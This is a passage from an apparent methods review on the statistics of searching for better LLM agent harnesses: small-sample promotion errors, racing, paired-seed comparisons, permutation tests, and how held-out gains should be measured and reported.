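The rules did worse than chance on the banking tasks and much better than chance on the command-line tasks. In all four groups, the parent with the highest test score was not the one with the largest improvement.

Part of that last result comes from how Wang and colleagues measured improvement. They subtracted the parent's own test score, so a parent that was lucky on the test looks strong but appears to improve less. There were also only four groups, and three new candidates are not many for ranking parents. In one group, even the best parent's new candidates scored 2.0 points lower than the parent on average, so "best" there meant the smallest loss. If the goal is the strongest final harness, extending a strong parent may still work well even when the expected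 gain is small. The results do suggest that a rule for picking the final winner may not be a good rule for picking parents, and that a paper should state both.

Wang and colleagues then revised one of the search methods. Their version still extends the parent with the highest validation score, but it breaks ties first in favor of the parent that does worse than the starting agent on the fewest tasks, then by a seeded random draw. It accepts a new candidate with the same score as its parent only if the candidate is cheaper to run. The revised method's average success rate was 3.8 to 10.0 percentage points higher than the original's in all four settings. Because the revision also changed how the search diagnoses failures and writes new versions, the experiment doesn't show how much the tie-breaks contributed.

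## What goes wrong when only a few rollouts can be afforded?

Long rollouts cost so much to run that many searches base each selection decision on only three to ten of them. The upward bias of the best score, derived earlier, shrinks only with the square root of the number of seeds. Small samples also lead the search to adopt changes that don't help and reject changes that do.

### Thirty rounds with 5 to 100 rollouts

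In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) improved the harness of a robot agent and varied the number of rollouts used to decide whether to accept each change. The agent, the coding program Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, looks at screenshots of a simulated robot arm and moves a virtual gripper with a few tools. In each round, a proposer using the same model reads the full records of the development rollouts and makes one change to the harness. The new version attempts the same fixed cases, each a task with a seed, and replaces the current harness only if it succeeds on more of them.

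Wei and colleagues ran four searches from the same baseline harness for 30 rounds each, varying only the number of development cases. They then ran each final harness on 100 held-out cases from ten other tasks, where the baseline succeeded 51% of the time. They also tested four other versions from each search, and the last column averages all five.

| Rollouts per evaluation | Development success, baseline to final | Promotions in 30 rounds | Held-out success, final harness | Held-out success, five versions |
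|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 1 | 47% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 3 | 54% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 2 | 51% | 52.8% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 8 | 67% | 61.0% |

Only the search with 100 rollouts clearly improved on the baseline. The search with ten rollouts had the highest development score, seven successes in ten cases, but its final harness succeeded on only 54% of the held-out cases. All five versions from the smallest search did worse than the baseline.

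The experiment ran only one search per setting, so another run with ten rollouts might have ended quite differently. The 16-point gain has a standard error of about 7 points, and the differences among the three smaller searches are within the noise. The largest search also used about 20 times as many rollouts in total as the smallest, so the experiment shows the effect of a bigger budget but gives little evidence about how to divide a fixed one. Its proposer also read more records and saw all ten development tasks, while five cases can cover at most half of them. Better proposals may therefore explain as much of the gain as better selection. Because the held-out tasks were new, a low held-out score may reflect poor transfer between tasks as well as luck on the development seeds.

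### Lucky promotions and long stalls

The table shows how the promotion rule performs with small samples. It assumes that the current harness has a true success rate of 40%, and that the harness and a candidate each play a fresh, independent set of games. It gives the chance that the candidate wins strictly more games than the harness.

| Candidate's true rate | 5 games | 20 games | 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
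| 30% (worse) | 25% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% (equal) | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% (better) | 50% | 68% | 91% |

With five games, the rule promotes a clearly worse candidate a quarter of the time and misses a clearly better one half the time. With 100 games, it still promotes many candidates that are no better, but those do little harm.

The one promotion in Wei and colleagues' smallest search may have been luck. It raised development success from one of five cases to two, but the unchanged baseline also solved two of the same five cases in a separate evaluation for another experiment.

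A lucky promotion can then block later ones. In Wei and colleagues' printed algorithm, the current harness keeps the score that earned its promotion, although another passage describes running both harnesses every round. Under the printed version, if a harness happens to win four games out of five, only a candidate that wins all five can replace it. A candidate with a true win rate of 50% does that about 3% of the time.

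Ties made the stalls worse. The smallest search promoted a candidate in round 3 and then rejected 27 in a row, and Wei and colleagues report that most candidates in the two smallest searches tied exactly with the current harness. If each candidate had an independent 40% chance of solving each case, about a third would have solved three or more of the five. Ties that frequent suggest that almost every version solved the same cases and failed the rest. A real improvement goes unnoticed on such a set unless it solves one of the cases that the other versions failed.

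Fewer rollouts are enough to detect a large gain. Wei and colleagues also ran four rounds in a simulated kitchen, where the baseline succeeded in 2 of 100 development rollouts and the first candidate in 26. If those are the true rates, the candidate would have beaten the baseline about three-quarters of the time with just five rollouts each. Most searches start from a harness that already works, so gains that large are rare.

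### Accepting every revision

In a second set of searches, Wei and colleagues kept every revision, regardless of its score. Over 20 rounds, development success fell from 40% to 0% with five rollouts, from 30% to 10% with ten, and from 40% to 15% with 20. With 100 rollouts, it rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, then dropped to 34% in round 8 and was at 38% in round 10. Each revision built on the last, so the search could not return to an earlier version after a bad edit.

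Some of this contrast comes from how Wei and colleagues ran the experiment. They stopped these searches once the downward trend was clear, which makes a low final score more likely, and they report no held-out results for them. The fall from 42% to 38% is also well within the noise. Under the stricter rule, the recorded score of the current harness cannot fall, even if the harness gets worse.

The rejected candidates are better evidence for the strict rule. With 100 rollouts, 22 of the 30 candidates scored no higher than the current harness, many of them far lower, and a search that accepts every candidate would have kept all 22. But the rule's benefit is limited by how accurate the scores are. Among the 20 evolved versions that Wei and colleagues tested on held-out cases, promoted versions averaged 54.0% and rejected ones 50.9%.

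### A winning edit that never ran

With few rollouts, a search can select an edit that does nothing. The plain Meta-Harness search in Balatro chose a candidate named `face_exposure_shop_hook`, which was supposed to warn the agent while it was shopping about The Plant, a boss that disables all face cards. Che and colleagues looked for four phrases from the warning in the 517 requests that the harness sent to the model during three development games. They found none, and trace the failure to a programming error.

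The harness's lead of 2.3 rounds over the baseline in the final games on the development seeds must therefore be ordinary variation. Che and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.7 rounds for DemoEvolve's gain over the baseline across all five seeds, which implies that results of single games on the same seed have a standard deviation of about 5 rounds. The difference between two averages of nine games then has a standard error of about 2.4 rounds.

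Anyone with complete logs can repeat this kind of audit:

1. Write down what the edit should change and when, for example a phrase that should appear in the prompt whenever the agent enters a shop with many face cards.
2. Save every request exactly as the model receives it. The source code isn't enough, since it may contain a warning that never reaches the prompt.
3. Count how often the phrase appears in the situations where it should.
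4. Search for a phrase that every prompt contains, to make sure the search itself works.

For an edit that doesn't change the prompt, such as a new rule for retrying failed actions, the harness can log each time the rule runs. If the count is zero, the researcher still has to find out whether the code is broken or the situation the rule handles never arose.

Two systems build such checks into the search. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) load each candidate once before running any rollouts, and reject it if the edited text or tool description is missing from what the agent receives. This catches edits to files that the agent never reads, but it can't show whether the agent will use what it receives. In one of their searches, a candidate added a set of instructions for the agent to open when needed. The candidate passed this check, but the agent never opened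 the instructions in the test rollouts, and the system rejected it.

*Raven* (2026), by EverMind AI, requires the proposer to specify before the evaluation which logged event will show that the edit ran. If that event never occurs in the test rollouts, *Raven* rejects the candidate regardless of its score.

Even when an edit runs, a higher score may have nothing to do with it. Xu and colleagues therefore have language models compare the records from both harnesses, and accept an edit only if the models can trace a newly solved task or a more reliable success to it. In 19 comparisons from four searches, a rule based only on pass rates would have accepted 10 edits, while theirs accepted 5. With one rejected edit, the pass rate on the small test batch rose by 50 points, but the models could not trace any newly solved task to the edit.

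When the search used the pass-rate rule instead, the final harnesses solved 2 fewer of 40 test tasks, 3 fewer of 67 and 6 fewer of 72 on three benchmarks. Each result comes from a single search with one attempt per test task, so the results give only modest support to the stricter rule.

### How often tuning ends below its starting point

Searches over the settings of learning algorithms give a rough idea of how often selection does harm, because researchers have published thousands of them with both validation and test scores. Schneider and colleagues' rate of about 10%, mentioned earlier, counts searches whose final setting was worse than the default or the first one tried. It leaves out the 38.5% of searches in which test performance never improved by more than 0.001, because their measure divides by that improvement, so the rate across all searches could be higher or lower. Among the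 searches they included, the rate ranged from almost zero in one collection to more than 15% in two others.

Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each to model what raised the odds of any overtuning, however slight.

As expected, the odds were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. They were also about 40% lower when each score was an average over five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation instead of the result of one split. The odds were three to five times as high for flexible learning algorithms as for a simple linear one. Longer searches were also riskier, but nearly all of the increase came in the first half of the search.

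Scoring by log loss, which accounts for how confident each prediction was, led to overtuning slightly more often than scoring by accuracy, but the relative loss was less than half as large. The choice between counting wins and counting rounds survived in a harness search is similar.

A harness search with five seeds has far less data than any of these, and a proposer that can rewrite code has more freedom than any of the learning algorithms. Both are reasons to expect a rate above 10%. But a typical harness search tries 20 to 60 candidates instead of 500, so the 10% figure doesn't apply directly.

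### More candidates or more seeds

With a fixed number of rollouts, testing each candidate on more seeds means trying fewer candidates. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, studied this trade-off for a reinforcement learning algorithm, where every test means training a new agent. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they gave random search 100 training runs, repeated the search 40 times, and retrained each chosen setting 20 times to measure its true quality.

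The average reward was 139 with one run per setting, 123 with three and 106 with five. With only 25 runs in total, it was 112, 86 and 70. Repeating each setting therefore lowered the reward, and lowered it more when there were fewer runs in total. On a second, harder task with 100 runs, one run and five runs per setting did about equally well.

The pole-balancing search drew its settings at random from very wide ranges, so many were probably terrible, and one run is enough to spot those. Harness candidates are usually edits of a working version, so they differ less from each other, which makes repeated tests more valuable.

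### Racing and successive halving

In a race, all candidates start on the same few seeds, the worst are dropped, and the rest continue on new seeds, so the better candidates get more rollouts. Successive halving is a race with a fixed schedule that removes half the candidates at each stage. SMAC's standard mode, described earlier, works similarly.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, choose among harnesses for coding tasks with a race that eliminates candidates in stages. The current harness runs in every stage, can't be eliminated, and is replaced only if a candidate scores strictly higher. To test the race by itself, they ran 12 candidates on 160 tasks, then repeated the selection using only part of the results. With 40% of the rollouts, the race picked harnesses that averaged 65.3% on the full set, compared with 65.7% for the best candidate.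 Dividing the same number of rollouts equally among all the candidates led to worse picks.

That 40% is still about 1,500 rollouts, since each candidate attempted each task twice. The gap of 0.4 points compares the race with the full results, which may themselves rank the wrong candidate first because the 65.7% is the best of 12 noisy scores.

A race can eliminate the best candidate early. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that at stage r every score is within ε_r of the candidate's true value. If the best candidate drops out, some survivor scored at least as high, so that survivor can be worse by at most 2ε_r. Adding up K stages gives

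true value of best − true value of winner ≤ 2(ε_1 + … + ε_K)

The limit is reassuring only when there are many rollouts. With 20 candidates and three games each, the ε in the formula exceeds 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the limit guarantees nothing.

Hertel and colleagues found that pruning can make results worse. On the pole-balancing task, successive halving beat random search with 25 runs (125 against 112) but fell slightly behind with 100 (134 against 139). Their version stopped agents early in training, when slow learners may score poorly. A race over seeds avoids this problem because every rollout is a complete game, but luck can still affect which agents are cut early.

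### Confirming the leaders on new seeds

A simpler plan, used in *Raven*, is to screen every candidate on a random subset of the development tasks and run only those that pass on the full set. With 100 tasks, three attempts per task, ten rounds of four candidates, a 20-task screen and one candidate passing per round, this takes at most 5,700 rollouts, compared with 12,300 for running every candidate on every task. But the screen compares each candidate's new score with the parent's stored score, which is probably too high because the parent was selected partly for that score. Good candidates may therefore fail the screen.

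Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by running both harnesses again. A candidate that passes its first test goes to a confirmation round of the same size, which repeats at most two tasks from the first test and otherwise uses tasks new to the candidate where possible. The candidate replaces the current harness only if it also wins this round. Before writing any candidate, the system diagnosed failures from the baseline's rollouts on all 30 development tasks, so the confirmation tasks are not entirely fresh. In a seeded game, the researcher can run the confirmation round on development seeds that the proposer has never seen.

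Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by Lévesque (2018) on 118 datasets, in which reserving data for the final choice made the chosen settings generalize worse because it left less data for tuning. A confirmation round in a game has a similar drawback, since its rollouts could have tested more candidates.

### Dividing 60 rollouts

A typical Balatro search by Che and colleagues has about 60 development rollouts, from 20 candidates on three seeds. Other ways to spend them can be compared with a simple model. Suppose the candidates' true averages vary with standard deviation τ, and single games vary around those averages with standard deviation σ. With K candidates and n games each, the winner's score lies on average κ_K·√(τ² + σ²/n) above that of the average candidate, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, as before. Only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) of that lead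 is real, so the winner's true advantage is on average

κ_K · τ² / √(τ² + σ²/n)

All figures in the table are in rounds, and σ is 5, roughly the value for Balatro. "Similar" candidates have τ = 1 and "varied" ones have τ = 2.5. In the last row, 12 candidates play three games each, then the best three play eight more each on new seeds, and only those later games decide the winner.

| Use of 60 rollouts | True advantage, similar candidates | True advantage, varied candidates | Overstatement of winning score, similar candidates |
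|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates, 3 games each | 0.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 candidates, 5 games each | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 candidates, 10 games each | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 candidates, 20 games each | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 12 candidates, then 3 confirmed | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

When candidates are similar, how the games are divided has little effect on the winner's true quality but greatly affects how much its score overstates that quality. With 20 candidates on three seeds, the winning score is about 5 rounds too high, which is eight times the winner's real advantage. The two-stage plan does slightly better than the others in both cases, but a candidate that is truly 2 rounds better than average still fails to reach the confirmation stage about half the time when the other candidates are similar. Including the baseline in both stages would take 11 more games, or about $23.

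Successive halving is another way to use the same 60 games. Sixteen candidates would play one game each, the best eight would play two more each, the best four another four each, and the last two another six each. The first cut would depend on a single game per candidate, so a candidate 2 rounds better than average would be eliminated about a third of the time.

When candidates vary a lot, trying only three loses more than a third of the advantage of trying 12 or 20. The real loss is probably larger, because the model treats candidates as independent draws, while a real proposer learns from each failure. The model also measures the advantage over the average candidate, which may be worse than the baseline. In Wei and colleagues' largest search, only 8 of 30 candidates were promoted, so three picked at random would include none of them about 38% of the time. The TerminalBench-2 search described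 at the start would have found no improvement if it had stopped after six candidates.

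## How should the held-out result be measured and reported?

Once the selection rule has picked a winner, the final measurement has four steps:

1. Freeze the winner. Save its exact code, the model version and the settings, and decide how many held-out seeds to use.
2. Run the winner and the baseline harness on the same held-out seeds.
3. On each seed, subtract the baseline's score from the winner's.
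4. Publish the average difference, with an interval based on how much the differences vary.

The baseline needs new games because its earlier scores come from other seeds, and perhaps from another version of the model. Che and colleagues point out that exact replay can depend on how a provider serves the model. Alternating between the two harnesses spreads any change in serving over both. If a harness keeps notes between games, the researcher should reset them before each seed, or the later games will depend on the earlier ones. The researcher should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the interval excludes zero leads to false gains too often.

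### Why pairing helps

In the invented dice example, candidate B averaged 74 points on the twelve held-out seeds and the baseline averaged 57. Suppose the games went like this:

| Seed | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 63 | 81 | 85 | 77 | 63 | 83 | 61 | 94 | 48 | 96 | 59 | 78 |
| Baseline | 41 | 72 | 55 | 63 | 38 | 80 | 49 | 66 | 52 | 75 | 33 | 60 |
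| Difference | 22 | 9 | 30 | 14 | 25 | 3 | 12 | 28 | −4 | 21 | 26 | 18 |

Each harness's scores have a standard deviation of about 15, but the two harnesses tend to score high or low on the same seeds, so the differences on each seed have a standard deviation of only 10.5. Dividing by √12 gives a standard error of 3.0. With twelve seeds, the 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors each way, so the interval for the gain runs from 10 to 24 points. Treating the 24 games as unrelated would give a standard error of 6.1 and an interval from 4 to 30.

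The benefit of sharing seeds depends on the correlation ρ between the two harnesses' scores across seeds. If both harnesses' scores have the same variance, n shared seeds are as informative as n/(1 − ρ) separate seeds per harness. In this example ρ is 0.76, so twelve shared seeds are as informative as 49 separate ones per harness.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, applied this to a simulated economy in which a government learns to set taxes, comparing versions with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. In one setting, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

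The correlations in that simulator ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, partly because each seed fixed all the randomness, including the learning process's. An environment seed doesn't fix a language model's sampling, so pairing will usually help harness comparisons less. In the game where half the seeds have an 80% win rate and the rest 20%, ρ is 0.36, and 30 shared seeds give as precise a comparison as 47 separate ones. Pairing can widen the interval if the correlation is negative, as when a cautious harness does best on the seeds where a bold one fails.

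### Two games per seed with the seats swapped

In Liar's Dice, Che and colleagues played every held-out seed twice, swapping seats for the second game, and averaged the two rewards. Thirty seeds give 60 games per harness but only 30 independent observations, because the two games on a seed are related.

Averaging the two games on each seed and computing the standard error from the 30 averages gives the right result. Treating the 60 games as independent can make the standard error too large or too small. If the dice alone decided which seat won on each seed, the agent would win one game and lose the other. Every average would be exactly 0.5 and the true standard error would be zero, but treating the games as independent would give 0.065. If instead some seeds are hard for the agent in both seats, so that the two results have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 0.079.

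Che and colleagues do this for each harness separately. Both harnesses played the same 30 seeds, so an interval for the seed-by-seed differences would also have accounted for the pairing.

### Games that fail

Che and colleagues include a Liar's Dice comparison in their main results only if both harnesses completed all 30 seeds without model errors, timeouts or substitute replies. They count illegal moves and replies that the software can't parse as the agent's own behavior.

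The rule accepts or rejects a whole comparison, so nobody can use it to drop a few lost games. But it is strict. If each of a comparison's 120 games has a 1% chance of a timeout, only 30% of comparisons will pass. Che and colleagues report results for all six planned comparisons but don't state whether any failed at first and had to be rerun.

Excluding or repeating failed games is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the harness. However, a harness that sends long prompts or makes many model calls can cause its own timeouts, often in long, difficult games. Suppose a harness finishes 80 of 100 games, wins 48 of those 80, and would have won only 5 of the 20 that timed out. Excluding the timeouts gives a win rate of 0.60, but the rate would have been 0.53 with unlimited time. If the same time limit applies in real use, the timeouts are losses and the rate is 0.48.

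A researcher who drops a seed for one harness must drop it for the other too, to keep the pairs intact. The researcher can then bound the effect of the missing seeds by filling in their worst and best possible results. For example, if 28 of 30 win-or-lose seeds show an average gain of 0.20, the gain on all 30 lies between 0.12 and 0.25.

### Repeated rollouts are not new seeds

When a benchmark has only a few held-out seeds, researchers often run each one several times. With n shared seeds and R rollouts per harness on each, the variance of the average gain is

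2(σ_g² + σ_ε²/R)/n

Extra rollouts reduce only the rollout noise (σ_ε²), not the variation in how well seeds suit a harness (σ_g²). The table shows an example with σ_g² = 0.04 and σ_ε² = 0.16.

| Held-out seeds | Rollouts per seed | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Unlimited | 0.20 |

The first three rows use the same number of rollouts, so they would be equally precise if the gain were the same on every seed, but two seeds are too few to tell whether it is.

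*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated rollouts on the same seeds can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but a precise estimate of generalized accuracy requires more seeds.

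Gains on the data used for search can differ a lot from gains on held-out data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using one year's data, and the gains over the starting code were far larger than the differences between agents. On a later year's data, those gains shrank by two thirds. More runs on the original year would have measured the original gain more precisely but would not have revealed the drop.

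### DemoEvolve's significance test

Che and colleagues tested whether DemoEvolve's gains over the baseline in Balatro and Slay the Spire 2 could be due to chance. Each harness played each of the five seeds three times. If the choice of harness made no difference, every way of assigning the harness labels to a seed's six results, three to each harness, would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to do this for one seed, so five seeds allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, relabelings. The p-value is the share of relabelings that produce an average difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

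The p-value was 0.023 for Balatro and 0.00004 for Slay the Spire 2, where only about 126 of the 3.2 million relabelings did as well as the actual labeling. Correcting for testing two games doubled the Slay the Spire 2 p-value and left the Balatro one unchanged.

The method is sound, but three of the five seeds are the development seeds, and in Balatro those three account for 75% of the total gain. The p-values therefore don't rest on held-out evidence alone, and a small p-value could partly reflect fitting to the development seeds.

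With only the two held-out seeds, there are 20 × 20 = 400 relabelings. The real labeling and its mirror image always count, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/400, or 0.005, which is small enough for a useful test.

The paper gives average progress rather than individual scores, but its success rates allow a similar test. In Slay the Spire 2, DemoEvolve cleared the first act in all six held-out games, and the baseline cleared it in one. Eight of the 400 relabelings give a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.02. In Balatro, DemoEvolve finished four of its six held-out games and the baseline finished two. The p-value is at least 0.5, however the successes were split between the seeds. Average progress contains more information than success, but the held-out Balatro gain of 3.2 rounds is only about 1.1 standard errors. The held-out evidence is therefore good for Slay the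 Spire 2 and weak for Balatro.

Even the Slay the Spire 2 result applies only to those two seeds. Relabeling games within a seed can show that the harness made a difference on that seed, but not that it would on another. To support a claim about new seeds, a test has to treat each seed as one observation. One such test flips the sign of each seed's average gain in every possible combination. Two seeds allow four combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.5. The lowest possible p-value is about 0.06 with five seeds and 0.03 with six. A confidence interval would also be wide with only two seeds. If the gains were 9 and 12 floors, the 95% interval for the average gain over all seeds would run from −9 to 30, which includes zero.

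These calculations use no other knowledge about the game. Large gains on both held-out seeds make it unlikely that the harness had merely memorized the development seeds, but two seeds are too few to estimate the typical gain on a new seed.

The published confidence intervals also treat the five seeds as fixed, because they come from resampling only the three games that each harness played on each seed. Resampling from only three values understates their spread, which makes the intervals about 18% too narrow on average. Correcting for this would widen the Balatro interval from 1.6–8.7 rounds to roughly 0.8–9.5.

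### One harness or the search method

An interval for a frozen harness helps someone decide whether to use that harness. Someone choosing a search method also needs to know how much the winner varies from one search to the next.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance of a score from one search and one test is

σ² + τ²

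where σ² is the variance between repeated tests of the same harness, and τ² is the variance in true quality between the products of repeated searches. To estimate τ², they take the variance of the products' average scores and subtract σ²/M, the noise that remains after averaging M tests. They ran 1,030 searches with seven methods, usually eight for each combination of method, model and benchmark, and tested every product 8 or 16 times.

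In some settings, the search run affects the score far more than test noise does. With the model GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, the starting harness scored 18.8% and the products of Meta-Harness averaged 22.6%. Test noise (σ) was 2.2 percentage points, and the spread between searches (τ) was 12.3. Repeated tests of one winner would therefore vary by only a few points, but a new search could easily produce a winner that scores 12 points higher or lower. Even with eight searches, the standard error of the method's average is about 4.4 points, which is more than the 3.8-point gain over the starting harness. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, τ for Meta-Harness was about 1.5 points and σ was about 3.5.

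Whether to spend money on more searches or on more tests of each search's product depends on where the variation comes from. In nine papers surveyed by Zeng and colleagues, the median lead over the strongest competing method was 3.4 points. Reliably detecting a difference that small on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 searches per method if each product is tested once, but only about 3 if each is tested many times. On OfficeQA, repeated testing reduces the number only from 10 to 5, because more of the variation comes from the searches. None of the 178 results in the nine papers had an error bar, and only six were averaged over more than one search.

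Power calculations for fixed agents don't cover the variation between repeats of the improvement process. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a one-point improvement 36, but those runs repeatedly test finished agents on the same 500 tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated the improvement process itself for two methods that let an agent learn by keeping written notes. The variance between runs was higher than for agents without these methods in 71% of cases, and the best and worst runs of one experiment differed by up to 10 points.

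### Reporting every search

*SIMAUTHOR* (Wang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) shows a good way to report repeated searches. A language model writes and revises programs that simulate medical signals, such as heart sounds and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Programs are scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their signals resemble real recordings. For each of six conditions, the researchers ran three searches of 100 attempts each. They took the program with the best search score from each search, tested it on held-out recordings, and published all three results and their median. They did not use held-out scores to choose a program or a search.

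| Condition | Starting program | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular septal defect | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Long QT syndrome | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
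| Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

All 18 searches improved on the starting program. Publishing only the best held-out result for each condition would have raised the reported scores by 0.04 on average, and by 0.10 for COPD. With only three searches, the 95% interval for the method's average COPD score runs from 0.26 to 0.76, which is far above the starting program's score but very wide. The comparison method that generates 100 independent programs ran only once per condition, so its variation is unknown.

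A user who can run three searches might keep the winner with the best search score. This is also legitimate, as long as the report describes that winner as the result of three searches. In this data, selecting this way would have given the median held-out score for four conditions and a higher score for two. Wang, Piao and colleagues select this way in a separate experiment that trains a classifier on simulated ECGs.

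Other papers leave it unclear what they repeated. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*, reveal test scores only after freezing their selections. They describe most results as averages over "five independent runs", which could be five searches or five tests of one harness. Some of the standard deviations are 0.0, meaning that all five runs solved the same number of the 100 test tasks. This would be surprising for separate searches, and even for repeated tests, because the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 similar tasks would correspond to roughly 1.6 to 4 points on 100 tasks.

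### What to disclose

For the dice game, a complete report could fit in a short table.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Development 1–4, validation 5–8, held-out 9–20; no earlier use of the held-out seeds |
| Candidates tried | 20, plus the baseline |
| Selection rule | Highest average on seeds 5–8, with a dated record from before the held-out games |
| Ties | Two candidates tied for first place; the earlier one won under the rule |
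| Exclusions | No seeds dropped; one held-out game replayed after a provider outage |
| Searches | One, so no estimate of variation between searches |
| Selection scores | Winner 88, baseline 55 |
| Held-out scores | Winner 74, baseline 57; gain 17, 95% interval 10 to 24; one rollout per seed |

Listing the selection and held-out scores separately shows how much of the apparent gain disappeared on the held-out seeds. A report on several searches should give the result of each one. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing estimates of both σ and τ.

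Che and colleagues disclose most of these items. If they also reported the score for every seed and rollout, anyone could repeat the significance test for progress using only the held-out seeds.

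## Do gains found by search hold up on held-out tests?

Gains found by search often hold up on held-out tests, but they are usually smaller than the gains seen during the search, and they depend heavily on how good the agent was to begin with. Searches that start from a simple harness have produced large improvements on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, while those that start from a strong one have often gained little, and some have made the agent worse.

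### Gains over simple and strong harnesses

The largest set of results comes from *HarnessOpt-Bench*, where the proposer never sees anything from the test set. Five language models acted as proposers on four benchmarks: OfficeQA, Terminal-Bench, BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of texts) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant). Each model worked through three different coding programs, with three searches per combination, which makes 180 searches. The gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that a search achieved:

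g = (test score of chosen harness − test score of baseline) / (1 − test score of baseline)

An increase from 0.34 to 0.67, for example, is a gain of 0.5.

All 60 combinations of model, coding program and benchmark had a positive held-out gain when averaged over three searches. The average gains ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 on Terminal-Bench and from 0.21 to 0.67 on OfficeQA. The GAIA gains mean less because the baseline there was a stub that scored zero, so any working program would improve on it. The best combinations scored higher than the best of the five ready-made agent programs on OfficeQA (0.78 against 0.73) and BrowseComp-Plus (0.76 against 0.70), but lower on Terminal-Bench (0.45 against 0.61) and GAIA (0.45 against 0.51).

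In 115 of the 162 searches with a validation score, the final test score was still below the best validation score the proposer had seen. About half, or 81, would have been if the two sets were equally hard and there were no selection bias. The developers point out that this result can't separate overfitting from a mismatch between the sets. Comparing the baseline's scores on the two sets, as was done for Slay the Spire 2, would show how much of the drop comes from easier validation cases.

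On two benchmarks, the developers repeated the experiment with better baselines. Each row of the table averages 45 searches.

| Benchmark | Baseline's test score | Average gain g | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.000 | 0.310 | 31.0 |
| GAIA | 0.475 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| GAIA | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.000 | 0.309 | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.241 | 0.132 | 10.0 |
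| Terminal-Bench | 0.380 | 0.019 | 1.2 |

With the strongest GAIA baseline, 5 of the 15 combinations of model and coding program made the agent worse on average. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain these small gains, since g already adjusts for it. The strongest Terminal-Bench baseline had an obvious weakness. It was a slow build of the agent OpenCode that ran out of time in 45 of 111 trials. The standard build timed out in 9 and scored 0.607. The searches recovered almost none of that difference, although the cause may have been outside the code the proposer could change.

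Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the most favorable results in *HarnessFlow*. Their search keeps every earlier version in a tree and can return to an old one instead of always extending the latest. They allowed the search 15 candidates on each of six benchmarks and ran every candidate five times on 92 to 105 validation tasks, or about 500 rollouts per score. On separate test sets of 186 to 210 tasks, the chosen harness beat each benchmark's reference agent by 4.2 to 21.7 points, raising the average score from 58.6% to 69.5%. Meta-Harness, with the same number of candidates, also beat the reference agent on all six benchmarks and averaged 65.5%.

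The search's advantage was again smaller against a well-engineered harness. It scored 4.7 points higher than OpenAI's Codex, the best hand-built program in the comparison, which averaged 64.8% with the same model. Some of that gain also reflects human engineering, because the proposer could copy from a library of ready-made components for memory, control flow and tool use. The best validation scores averaged 74.2%, well above the search's test average, which could again mean overfitting or easier validation tasks. The published standard deviations cover repeated test runs but not repeated searches.

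An average gain is also hard to interpret if researchers leave out losses. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies for improving machine-learning research code, and tested each search's best program, chosen by validation score, on hidden data. It counted every result below the baseline as zero. Under that rule, a search that changes nothing would show an average improvement of 0.4 times the standard deviation of the test noise. Readers can still use the scores to rank the strategies, but not to tell how often a search made the code worse.

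### Would repeated attempts do as well?

A search uses many rollouts, and the harness it produces may also use more computation per task than the baseline. In one OfficeQA search in HarnessOpt-Bench, successive versions made three, four, five and then six attempts at each question. Running the baseline several times per question might have produced similar results.

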